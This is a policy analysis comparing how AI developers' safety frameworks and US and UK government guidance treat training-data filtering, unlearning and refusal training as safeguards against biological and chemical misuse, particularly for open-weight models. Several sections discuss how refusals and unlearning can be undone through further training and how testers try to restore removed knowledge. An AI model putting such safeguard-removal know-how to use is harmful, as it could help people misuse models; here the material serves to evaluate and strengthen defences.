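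Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to rely mainly on classifiers that guard against dangerous use, with exemptions available to trusted users. It also plans to keep testing its defences and to protect the weights from theft. This approach has changed little since October 2024, when the company described four planned layers of protection on a page now titled Anthropic (2026), *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*. The layers, which all depend on Anthropic running the model, were access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to jailbreaks.

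Anthropic's recommendations to the industry leave more room for knowledge removal. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither ordinary use of a model nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Filtering could strengthen the part about theft, because a thief could run the model without its classifiers, but the model would still lack the knowledge. Anthropic expects developers to restrict the model's behaviour or detect misuse quickly, and to guard against opportunistic theft, but it does not propose this use of filtering.

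The *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't include filtering in its list of planned protections, even though Anthropic's own researchers have studied it for this purpose. On the company's Alignment Science blog, Chen and colleagues presented their filtering experiments as a way to address risks that the policy commits Anthropic to mitigating.

Meta relies most openly on refusals. Its mitigations for chemical and biological risks may include training the model to refuse and adding systems that block high-risk answers after deployment. To deploy a model above its "moderate or lower" risk level, Meta requires evidence that the model reliably refuses across relevant threats and typical attacks. When Meta plans to release the weights, it may take into account that adversaries could train the model further, but the protections it names for chemistry and biology are the ones such training can most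 easily undo.

### Why a refusal rate does not measure knowledge

Numerical standards from two companies show how these frameworks measure success. Meta gives an illustrative standard of at least 80 per cent refusals or safe responses on BioTIER, a test of whether models decline questions that could support biological weapons development. The standard drops to 40 per cent when testers use a typical set of attacks. In the passages quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries.

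An answer rate measures how often a model responds to questions it is supposed to decline. It measures behaviour rather than knowledge, because a model can decline a question whether or not it knows the answer.

Suppose a developer asks two models 100 restricted questions. The first model knows the answers but refuses 97 times. The second was trained on filtered data and has had no refusal training, so it attempts all 100 and gets nearly all of them wrong. If the developer measures only how often each model answers, the first scores 3 per cent and the second 100 per cent, so the first would pass a 5 per cent limit and the second would fail.

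The ranking could reverse after the developer published the weights. Someone who removed the first model's refusals would have a model that could answer most of the questions. The second model has no refusals to remove, so its user would still have to teach it the subject. Ranking models by answer rate alone can therefore favour the less durable safeguard.

Meta's scoring reduces this problem because it counts safe responses as well as refusals. Graders could pass the second model if they recognised that its answers were useless, though they might not judge a confident wrong answer about a dangerous subject to be safe. If they did pass it, both models would meet the standard, and the score would still not show which of them had the knowledge.

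Microsoft's definition of low risk has the same limitation. In the version METR quotes, a model belongs at the lowest risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it does not respond to questions about attacks or responds only with public information. Treating these two cases alike is reasonable for a hosted model, since the user gets no new help in either. For an open-weight model, the reason it does not respond matters, because that affects how easily someone can get it to respond.

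Companies already use methods that could distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that refuses to share it. OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and Meta may train a "helpful-only" version for the same purpose. The companies use these tests mainly to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. They rely more on refusal and jailbreak tests to decide whether those safeguards work. Knowledge removal is therefore more likely to show up in the capability assessment than in the later assessment of safeguards.

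### How filtering can count without being named

Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if testing shows that the model reaches none of the capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Meta likewise treats a model at its "moderate or lower" level as safe for broad deployment without specific protections against the threats in its framework. A developer could use filtering to keep a model within these limits, and neither rule would require the developer to list the filter as a safeguard.

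However, both companies want to know how dangerous a model would be before mitigations. On a strict reading, a developer that filtered its data would have to estimate what the model could have done if it had been trained on the removed documents. That might require a second training run on unfiltered data, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. In practice, developers will probably test only the filtered model.

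Unlearning is easier than filtering to separate from the baseline because the developer still has the model from before unlearning and can test both versions. A natural approach would be to measure inherent risk on the earlier version and count unlearning only when assessing residual risk. The same framework could therefore treat filtering as part of the model and unlearning as an added safeguard, even though both have the same aim.

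This route benefits a developer that filters well, because the developer gets credit for a model that cannot do the dangerous task, without having to predict how users will behave. It also avoids the problem with refusal rates, since a good capability test will detect knowledge that a model has merely learned not to share.

The filter may receive less scrutiny if it isn't named as a safeguard. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that a deployment is acceptably safe, only for a model that has reached a critical level. OpenAI's Safeguards Report similarly concerns models that need safeguards. If a filtered model tests just below the threshold, its developer may not have to explain which documents the filter missed or how long the protection would last under further training, even though an open-weight release would depend heavily on both. Capability tests that include further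 training can provide some of this information if the developer trains the model thoroughly enough on the missing subject.

### The industry's view of "capability limitation"

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) gives the clearest account of how developers regard knowledge removal. It uses the term "capability limitation" for methods that aim to prevent a model from having dangerous knowledge or abilities. The Forum distinguishes these from training that shapes behaviour, systems that detect misuse, access controls, and help for outside organisations that defend against AI-enabled threats.

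Data filtering, unlearning and distillation all count as capability limitation. Distillation means training a new model to reproduce selected abilities of an existing one. For example, a developer might distil a medical model that is good at diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The Forum thinks distillation could limit capabilities more fundamentally than safety training added afterwards. But it is unclear how well it would stop someone from rebuilding the missing ability, and a developer would need several specialised models to serve different users.

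The Forum treats filtering as the more established technique and lists distillation and unlearning under "exploratory methods". It warns that unlearning may be reversible with modest effort, and that a model may infer removed knowledge from related information it still has. The experiments on unlearning strongly support the first concern. There is less direct evidence about the second, which could also affect filtered models.

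The Forum concludes that developers should combine filtering with other protections. Its reasons include the overlap between legitimate and dangerous science, and the chance that a model will infer the missing knowledge or get it from a user. The Forum calls for research into which harmful outputs filtering can prevent by itself.

This advice counts knowledge removal as a safeguard but not as a sufficient one, which is sensible for a company that hosts its models. The Forum acknowledges that open-weight developers may need different practices. An open-weight developer that followed the advice could add refusal training or a method such as circuit breaking, but would still have no reliable way to oversee how people use its models.

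*Deep Ignorance* reported some of the best evidence, its tampering results, in August 2025, two months after the Forum's judgement. These results do not address the concern about information that users supply, but they weaken any argument that treats filtering and unlearning as similarly fragile. Google and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks since then without adding filtering to their lists, so a lack of published evidence in mid-2025 cannot fully explain its absence.

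### Why companies might filter without promising to

A company can filter its training data without making filtering part of its safety framework. OpenAI, for example, reported reusing GPT-4o's filters to prepare the data for its gpt-oss models, as Fortune noted in 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* allows for such filtering but does not require OpenAI to repeat it. The other frameworks examined here give even less assurance that a company will filter its next model.

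Timing is probably an important reason. Developers usually test a model, find that it has crossed a threshold and then choose safeguards. By then, filtering the training data would mean training the model again. Refusal training, classifiers and account checks fit this process much better because developers can add or improve them after testing. A commitment to filter would have to apply before training, based on a forecast of what the finished model could do.

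The frameworks do not rule out such early action. OpenAI plans to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and Google applies some mitigations during training. A company could promise to filter every model above a certain size, whatever its later test results, but some of that effort would be wasted on models that would have been harmless anyway.

Developers may also doubt that they can show how well a filter works. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers rely more on protections applied after deployment because they can implement and assess these more reliably. A company can attack its classifiers every week and repair any weakness it finds. To compare filters properly, it has to train several models, and the small ones it can afford to train may behave differently from its largest model. This is a good reason to prefer classifiers for a hosted model,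 but not for an open-weight one.

Removing knowledge also has commercial and scientific drawbacks. OpenAI notes in its list of changes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". A company that hosts its model can keep all of the model's biological knowledge, block dangerous requests from the public and make exceptions for vetted researchers. Anthropic's plan to exempt trusted users from its classifiers depends on this. With a filtered model, the knowledge is missing for everyone, so the company would need a second model or a modular one to make the same exceptions.

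Secrecy is another possible reason. Stella Biderman attributes the lack of published research to companies protecting their pretraining methods for competitive and copyright reasons, which could also explain the lack of commitments. A company that made a specific promise to filter would face questions about which sources it uses and what it removes. Anthropic reserves the right to withhold details of its training methods from the public versions of its Risk Reports, the regular assessments in which it describes the protections on its models.

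A practice can also become a limited commitment through those Risk Reports, without appearing in the main framework. If Anthropic describes a protection in a report, it commits either to keep its future practice consistent with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. If a report described filtering, the company could still stop filtering, but it would be harder to do so without disclosing it.

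Companies may want to keep their choice of methods open. Google says it may decide on specific protections only when a model reaches a capability level, because it cannot always predict what will be appropriate. Two drafts of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, differ in whether their summaries name a method. The August summary gives training data filtering as an example of the safety mitigations the developer must implement, while the November summary requires only "sufficient safety mitigations". METR does not present either draft as a recommendation, so the change is not evidence that it lost confidence in filtering.

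A general standard like this lets a developer adopt better techniques as they appear, and it could be stricter than a list if someone checked the results carefully. But outsiders can learn very little from it about whether a company will filter the training data for its next model. They have to wait for the documents that accompany the release, when it is too late to change the training data and, for an open-weight model, the weights may already be public.

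## What do the frameworks say about releasing weights above a threshold?

The frameworks from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all leave open the possibility of publishing the weights of a model that crosses a biological threshold, but none treats knowledge removal as enough to justify it. Publishing a model below the threshold is much easier, so filtering helps an open-weight developer more by keeping a model below the threshold than by serving as a safeguard for one above it.

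The four companies could reach different decisions about the same filtered model, mainly because they differ on how hard testers must try to restore the missing knowledge. They also differ on whether a company can publish weights that its own security rules require it to protect, and on how much to allow for similar models that are already public.

### Staying below the threshold or being safe above it

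A filter may keep enough knowledge out of a model that it stays below the threshold, in which case the company never has to assess safeguards. Or the company may place the model above the threshold based on what it could do without the filter, and then count the filter as a reason to release it anyway.

A model above the threshold faces many more requirements. The developer has to show that its safeguards work, get approval from senior staff and, in most frameworks, protect the weights from theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 11 of the 12 company policies it compared include rules on protecting weights, and nine include conditions for halting a deployment. Publishing the weights gives outsiders access to them, so an open-weight release above the threshold needs either an exception to the security rules or a lenient interpretation of them.

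Meta's description of biological risk shows why filtering could keep a model below a threshold. The description lists abilities that would make a model useful to people with low or moderate skill who want a known weapon. These include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, which a filter tries to remove. They also include the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts, which a filter would leave largely intact.

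### What each company requires above the threshold

Google sets two conditions for deploying a model that reaches one of its capability levels for misuse. Safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level, and the model must meet a security condition for its weights. For its critical level in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google recommends security strong enough to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google can also meet the security condition by judging that the benefits of releasing the weights "outweigh the risks".

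This exception applies only to security. However large the benefits, Google would still have to satisfy the deployment condition, and at the critical level it would also need a safety case. Most of the safeguards Google lists would be little use in that safety case, because they either depend on Google running the model or are easy for a downloader to remove. Filtering could partly make up for this. Google does not explain how it would weigh benefits against risks.

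Meta's 2025 framework had a "Do not release" rule for high-risk models. In April 2026, Meta replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations", so it may now deploy a high-risk model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. Its definition of deployment includes publishing weights, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the same standards cover open and closed models. The post also mentions filtering training data as one of Meta's protections, but doesn't specify what the filters remove.

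The new version is stricter about which models count as high-risk. Meta previously based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning it would be the essential factor. Now a model need only "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor. More models should therefore count as high-risk, but that classification no longer rules out release.

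The change matters in practice because Meta has returned to publishing weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that the company intended to focus on open-weight models. Meta has not committed to publishing everything, however. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October the company kept its more advanced Muse Wonder model closed, citing security and performance.

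Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, has four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model reaches "high" if, for example, it gives someone with a scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon. Microsoft then applies safeguards and tests the model again, and may deploy it only if the new rating is low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it pauses development and deployment.

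Google can let a judgement about benefits replace security measures, but Microsoft requires one in addition to safeguards. Even after safeguards have brought a model's rating down to low or medium, Microsoft staff must persuade senior executives that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft has no separate rule for publishing weights.

OpenAI requires both safeguards against misuse and strong security controls at its "High" level. It gives releasing weights as an example of a change that can make a model's earlier safety reports out of date, so a favourable assessment of a hosted model would not automatically apply to an open version. It also lists releasing weights among the access conditions that might vary between users. That could mean giving the weights of a "High" model to a few trusted organisations rather than letting anyone download them.

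These rules come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and may have changed since. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the "Critical" level. In 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached that level in cyber capability.

### One filtered model under four sets of rules

A hypothetical example shows where the rules diverge. A developer trains a large model and tests how much it would help a novice make a known biological weapon. The model scores 75 out of 100, above the threshold of 60. The developer then removes hazardous documents from the training data and trains a new model from scratch, which scores 35. Testers train the new model further on biology, as someone who downloaded it might. A modest effort raises its score to 50, and a much larger effort raises it to 70.

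The developer wants to publish the filtered model. Real developers would rarely pay for both training runs, and each company defines its threshold differently, but the example makes it possible to apply all four sets of rules to the same facts.

The outcome depends first on which score the company uses. Three of the companies would look beyond the 35:

- Meta trains a model further in the relevant subject if it is considering releasing the weights, to find an upper bound on what the model could do. This points towards the score of 70, although Meta may also consider the cost of an attack and other practical barriers.
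- OpenAI tries to measure what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the system, and suggests further training if it will release the weights. It could use either 50 or 70, depending on whom it has in mind.
- Microsoft includes further training among its test methods and scales the effort to the resources of likely attackers, so it faces the same choice.

Google might use the figure of 35. Its testers try to account for software built around the model, extra computing power and "other augmentations", but Google does not specifically mention further training. A careful tester would include further training for an open-weight release. If testers read the framework more narrowly, the filtered model would pass without anyone checking how quickly training restores the knowledge.

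Choosing between 50 and 70 is difficult because the person who retrains a model may not be the person who misuses it. A novice probably could not organise the larger effort, but a skilled group could, and could then publish the result for the novice to download. For an open-weight release, testers should therefore consider the most capable people who might share a modified copy, not just the novices whom the threshold describes.

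OpenAI might be cautious even if its testers reached only 50. It treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may find better methods. OpenAI also reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A developer that followed this practice might place the filtered model above the threshold unless it had good evidence that further training would stay ineffective.

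If the larger effort is realistic and the company accepts the score of 70, it could not sensibly use the filter to show that the remaining risk is low. It would need another safeguard that still works after the weights are released, or would have to keep the model on its own servers.

The rules diverge again if the company thinks only the modest effort is realistic. The requirements then depend on whether it treats the filtered model as a new model with a score of 50, below the threshold, or treats the filter as a safeguard on a model that would otherwise score 75.

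| Company | If it treats the filtered model as a new model scoring 50 | If it treats the filter as a safeguard on a model scoring 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Can release it, though a lower "tracked" level may still require safeguards | Can release it with a safety case and a judgement that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks |
| Meta | Can release it without specific protections against these threats | Must also show reliable refusals; no stated exception to the security rules |
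| Microsoft | Can release it if the rating is low or medium | Would probably pass the second test, but the security rules still reflect the original score |
| OpenAI | Can release it without a Safeguards Report | Can cite filtering as evidence of robustness; no stated exception to the security rules |

Under Meta's refusal standard, the developer might still have to add refusal training even if the filter reduced the model's ability to a moderate level. Anyone who downloaded the model could undo that training.

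Microsoft's second test suits filtering better because it is based on whether the model's capabilities have fallen to a low or medium level. But Microsoft's security rules make an open release difficult, because they set protection for the weights according to the model's score before safeguards. Its examples for a high-risk model include limiting access to the weights mainly to core researchers and safety and security staff. Microsoft also says it will tailor security to how it makes a model available, which might permit an open release, but it does not explain how.

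OpenAI names filtering as a possible safeguard, so the developer would have an unusually clear basis for claiming credit for it. The security controls are a problem here too, because they include strict limits on access to "High" models, and OpenAI does not explain how it could meet those limits while publishing the weights. Of the four frameworks, only Google's expressly resolves this conflict.

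A developer would therefore have a strong reason to present the filtered model as a new model rather than a dangerous model with a safeguard. This is reasonable if the testing is thorough, because the published weights lack the dangerous knowledge, and a rule based on a model that nobody will release could penalise the developer for having trained it. But the argument depends on the score of 50 being realistic, so the developer should publish how much further training its testers tried and what the results were.

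Microsoft chooses models for detailed testing based on general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A biology filter should leave most of these intact, so Microsoft would probably still test a filtered model in detail, even if the model knew little about pathogens. This is a sensible way to select models, because a developer cannot avoid the detailed tests just by removing the knowledge they measure.

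### When similar models are already public

A company may also argue that a release adds little risk because people can already download something equally capable. Suppose the developer in the example wants to publish its unfiltered model, which scores 75, and a public model already scores 73. Someone seeking help with a weapon would gain very little from the new release, so withholding it would mainly deprive legitimate users of a useful model.

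The four companies consider this argument at different stages. Microsoft may consider it when rating the model, because it looks at how much help the model gives beyond existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". A rival open-weight model could therefore lower a model's rating even though the model had not changed. If the rating fell to medium, the developer could release the unfiltered version without having to justify its safeguards.

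Google measures its critical biological level against a world without generative AI, so a rival's public model would not change the threshold. Google considers public models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are public and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. The EU code of practice has a separate exemption for models less capable than a public one.

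OpenAI also uses a fixed threshold, measured against the tools available in 2021, but it may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable protection. Meta compares each new model with similar ones, including other companies' models, but it has no specific rule for relaxing its safeguards based on that comparison. Its focus on catastrophes that would be impossible without general-purpose AI suggests a fixed baseline.

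When companies compare models, they need to account for further training, because two models that refuse equally often, or do equally well on general tests, may differ greatly in what they can do after it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes a better approach. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested versions that it had deliberately made as capable as possible in biology and cyber security, and compared them with other open and closed models.

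Existing models weaken the case for withholding a new model's weights only if people can freely download the existing ones. A hosted model may be just as capable, but its developer can still block requests and close accounts.

A new model that gives no better answers than its rivals may still reach more people if it is cheaper or easier to run. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, as able to run on a high-end desktop computer. Being able to run on a desktop does not show whether the model is dangerous, but it can put the model within reach of more people, so a comparison of test scores can understate what a release adds.

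A company can also get the comparison wrong. If it later discovers that its model was much more helpful to attackers than the public alternative, it cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded. It should therefore leave a larger margin for error than it would for a hosted model.

### Does each release lower the bar for the next?

The main objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that small increases in risk can add up to an increase that no company would have accepted in a single release. Suppose the best public model scores 40 on the invented test, and every developer considers an increase of 5 points acceptable. One company publishes a model that scores 45, another publishes one that scores 50, and so on. After seven releases, anyone can download a model that scores 75, although no developer raised the best public score by more than 5 points.

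A fixed threshold of 60 would have required safeguards from the fourth release onwards. But a developer that respects a fixed threshold may have to withhold a model after less careful competitors have published equivalents. Withholding it would then protect few people directly, though it might still avoid encouraging others to go further.

OpenAI has the most explicit protection against this process. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparable system with weaker safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. To avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

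These conditions would slow the decline but might not stop it. A company could still relax its safeguards every time a competitor did, as long as it stayed slightly more careful. The least careful developer would then strongly influence everyone else's standards. How well the conditions work depends largely on how strictly OpenAI interprets the one about overall risk, since a company that considers only the risk added by its own latest change will nearly always find it small.

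Filtering could help an open-weight developer meet OpenAI's condition of being more protective than a rival. The developer cannot offer better monitoring or account checks, because neither works once the weights are published. But if the rival's model has only refusal training, a filtered model of similar general ability would be harder to misuse. The public would get a model nearly as useful for most purposes, and an attacker would have little reason to choose it over the rival's model, which is already available.

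If a company is allowed to release an unfiltered model because an equivalent is already public, it also has little reason to pay for filtering that makes its model worse at biology. Google makes the related point that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Filtering a model prevents little additional harm once an unfiltered model of similar ability is available.

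The first developer to reach a dangerous level with an open-weight model cannot argue that an equivalent is already public. If it releases the model without filtering out the dangerous knowledge, later developers can use that release to argue that filtering theirs would achieve little. Filtering is therefore most valuable in the most capable open-weight releases, and a company should decide whether to use it before a competitor's release makes it seem pointless.

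## What do government safety institutes and agencies advise?

British and American agencies have advised developers to filter dangerous material out of training data, but only as one measure among several. The most detailed advice is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines. Under the draft, developers could count filtering or unlearning as a safeguard if they first had evidence that the technique worked. The institute did not set a standard for how well the technique had to work or suggest that either technique alone could justify publishing weights.

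The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's later announcements don't list a final version of the draft. The draft is still worth reading closely because it addresses questions that company frameworks mostly leave open, including when to plan a filter and how hard testers should try to restore the missing knowledge.

### Britain's 2023 list of safety practices

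In October 2023, just before it hosted the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which covers nine practices for leading AI companies to consider. Many leading companies had committed in July 2023 to six of them, including testing their models and protecting the weights. The government suggested adding controls on training data.

Under these controls, a company would look for training data likely to make its model more dangerous, and could then remove it. Both the company and outsiders would audit the data. The company would also use the results in its risk assessments. The government wanted companies to start these assessments before development because someone might steal or leak a dangerous model.

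Outside audits would be especially useful for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, researchers can test a model's knowledge, but they can't see which documents the developer removed or how many hazardous ones the filter missed.

The government called the list a "potential menu" and did not recommend any particular combination of practices. It also warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. The list therefore gets the grade "mention".

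### Which models the US draft covers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its guidelines for "dual-use foundation models", a term from a 2023 executive order. These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety. One example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons. A model still counts even if its developer adds technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting the dangerous ability.

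A model with refusal training is clearly covered, since it keeps the ability. An unlearned model probably is too, because researchers have often restored the missing knowledge with very little further training. A well-filtered model might not be, because it has no hidden ability for a user to unlock. Whether it is covered depends on whether someone could easily teach it the ability.

The institute doesn't define "easily", and the amount of text a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one varies widely between experiments. Further training would be easy for someone who already had the right text, but much harder for someone who had to find it.

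The size limit creates another difficulty, because the openly documented filtering experiments used models too small for these guidelines to cover.

The institute also limits the guidelines to marginal risk, an approach for which it cites a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes in the second draft.

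The draft counts existing AI models as part of the baseline. A competitor's open-weight release could therefore reduce the risk attributed to a new model and weaken the reason to filter, as with Microsoft's framework. The draft does not include a promise like OpenAI's to remain more protective than the competitor, so it offers less protection against a series of small increases in risk.

### Filtering and unlearning as recommended safeguards

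An appendix to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists four example safeguards under "Improve the model's training": filtering data, refusal training, unlearning, and training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards. A developer of open-weight models has good reason to combine the last of these with filtering, since both are meant to keep working after release.

The institute's example of dangerous biological data is sequence data, which represents genes or proteins as strings of letters, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered scientific papers. A chatbot developer that removed only sequences would leave most of the written science in place. The draft's later advice on chemistry and biology is broader and refers to viral and toxin data.

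The institute lists several kinds of unlearning but doesn't compare how long their effects last. Exact unlearning aims to produce the model the developer would have had without using the data. For a large model this usually means retraining, so in practice it is much like filtering the training data, only later. Approximate unlearning, such as RMU, adjusts the existing model and can leave the knowledge in the weights. A developer could follow the advice using either kind, but the level of protection could be very different.

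The institute lists filtering and unlearning separately, whereas OpenAI puts them in a single entry. It is also slightly more tentative about unlearning, asking developers only to "consider" it. One of the two works it cites on unlearning is about how to evaluate its robustness.

The institute warns that the effectiveness of all these safeguards can vary widely, and says developers should have empirical evidence before relying on them to prevent misuse. The draft therefore gets the grade "credit".

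### What evidence developers should have

The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes a pre-deployment process in which developers gather evidence about their safeguards, then assess the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, they consider adding safeguards, delaying the release or giving fewer people access.

The advice on testing suits open-weight models well. Testers should get the best performance they can from the model, including by fine-tuning it. Red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary interface to the parameters, and find the lowest level at which an attack succeeds. If real attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference.

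In the earlier example, the filtered model scored 35 against a threshold of 60. Its score rose to 50 after a modest amount of further training and to 70 after much more. A narrow reading of Google's framework might let testers stop at the first score. Under the US draft, testers should try to restore the knowledge, and a developer that had tried only the modest amount would have to consider what a better-funded group could achieve.

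The institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose afterward, as attackers can keep finding new ways to misuse it. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is severe or the estimate is uncertain, and both are true of an open-weight model that might help with biological weapons. A score of 50 could therefore be too close to the threshold.

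The institute also recommends checking how safeguards have performed on similar models already in use, including other companies' models. For example, a developer planning to copy the filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss should consider the later test that found it ineffective.

The draft gives much weaker guidance on what counts as enough. It sets no capability thresholds and lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could get the same results from the same tests on the same filtered model, make opposite decisions about publishing it, and both say they had followed the guidelines.

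### Planning a filter before training

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises companies to plan their safeguards before training a model. It recommends that they first study similar models already in use and forecast what their own model will be able to do. They would then list who might misuse those abilities and how, and decide which safeguards each ability will need.

If the forecast points to dangerous biological knowledge, the developer can still filter the training data. If the forecast is uncertain, the institute suggests testing more often during development and planning more safeguards. Closed models now routinely reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology, so a developer training a model of similar ability can expect it to reach that level too.

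Testing during training could also reveal that a filter has failed before the developer has paid for the whole run. But an early result might be misleading, because a model may not show a dangerous ability until late in training. The developer would need to compare the filtered model's results with those it would expect from an unfiltered model at the same stage, perhaps based on its previous models.

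The institute asks developers to weigh the benefits of planned safeguards against their drawbacks. A developer considering filtering would have to do this before it knew exactly how capable the model would be or who would want to use it. A company that had already decided to publish the weights would have a stronger case for filtering than one that expected to host the model.

### The limits of filtering for biology and chemistry

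The U.S. AI Safety Institute says in the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse that filtering and refusal training may reduce some risks while preserving useful abilities, but it gives three reasons for caution.

One problem is that a model may apply what it learned in permitted areas of biology to agents that the developer excluded. There is still little direct evidence of how serious this is, but it is consistent with the finding by Casper and colleagues that filters covering a whole field are more durable than those aimed at a narrow topic.

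The institute also warns that someone who steals the weights could train the model on the missing data. This is the most serious concern for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. The institute published the draft seven months before *Deep Ignorance*, so it did not have the best evidence that filtering can make such training much harder. That evidence weakens the objection, but the risk remains, especially from groups that can assemble suitable text.

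Filtering can also get in the way of legitimate research, a concern that later experiments support.

The institute includes unlearning in the general list of safeguards but not in this discussion. The omission may be for brevity, but a developer would find very little support here for unlearning as a defence against biological misuse.

Besides training, the institute singles out three approaches for chemistry and biology: detecting and blocking misuse, limiting access, and working with suppliers. Detection and access limits depend heavily on the developer being the one who runs the model. The institute believes basic restrictions of this kind can manage many of the risks by keeping out unsophisticated users, who are most likely to benefit when a company publishes a capable model without such restrictions.

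Work with suppliers is possible whether or not a developer hosts its model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers regardless of which model a customer has used. Such screening could stop some attempts that a filtered model failed to prevent, but it depends on other organisations and covers only some routes to a weapon.

### Which biological abilities are worth removing?

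The U.S. AI Safety Institute divides biological and chemical abilities into three groups by how useful they are for legitimate work. For hosted models, it suggests giving users different levels of access. The developer of an open-weight model has to make one choice for everyone, so the same groups have different implications for filtering.

| Group | Example | Suggested access to a hosted model | Implication for filtering an open-weight model |
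|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing literature and planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring | Removal would cost many legitimate users a great deal |
| High-impact dual-use | Solving problems in the laboratory | Also proof of institutional affiliation and closer monitoring | Both keeping and removing the ability could be costly |
| Predominantly harmful | Getting round biosecurity controls | Highly restricted, with continuous monitoring | Removal costs legitimate users little |

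Narrow filters tend to be less durable, so a developer may have to remove knowledge from the middle group as well as from the predominantly harmful group, which seems the obvious target. The middle group has much larger benefits to medicine. Filtering would also do less to limit abilities such as planning experiments, which depend only partly on specialist facts.

The institute also distinguishes between types of attacker. Its non-state examples are an organised group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone individual or small group with little expertise. It recommends predicting how well each safeguard would work against each type. With a filtered open-weight model, the lone individual might be unable to restore the knowledge, the trained scientist might not need it, and the organised group might be able to restore it and share the result.

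### How to test what a filtered model can do

The U.S. AI Safety Institute generally considers uplift studies better evidence than an expert's assessment of a model's answers. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who use the model with people who don't. The most thorough studies take place in a laboratory and use safe materials that pose similar technical problems, but they are slow and expensive.

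Uplift studies could show whether a filtered model that fails multiple-choice questions also fails to help people. The institute recommends paying particular attention to participants who do unusually well, even if the average improvement is small. This matters for a filtered model because it might be useful only to the few novices who already know some of the missing facts.

As a cheaper alternative, the institute suggests comparing a new model with one that researchers have already studied in a laboratory. If the new model does much worse on questions about laboratory problems, the developer might conclude that it poses less risk.

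This reasoning is less reliable for filtered models. In ordinary models, factual knowledge and practical helpfulness probably tend to rise together. Filtering could lower a model's score on factual questions while leaving much of its skill at planning and troubleshooting, so a low score might not mean that the model would be of little practical help. The institute's example avoids part of this problem by using questions about troubleshooting rather than isolated facts.

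The institute also recommends testing models with the tools users are likely to have, including systems that search scientific literature. Developers would then have to find out how much of the missing knowledge a filtered model could look up and use.

### Trying a model before publishing its weights

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider offering a model through a hosted interface before they publish the weights. During this trial, developers can still withdraw the model, change its safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

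A trial could reveal gaps in a filter. Thousands of users will ask questions that the developer's testers did not think of, and some may get more information about a dangerous subject than the tests suggested the model could give. The developer could then train a better-filtered version before publishing anything.

A trial is much less useful for testing how long the protection would last, because ordinary users of a hosted model cannot change its weights. The developer could let them train the model through the interface, but the institute warns that this can also weaken safeguards. The company's own testers would therefore have to do the further training while the public tried the hosted version.

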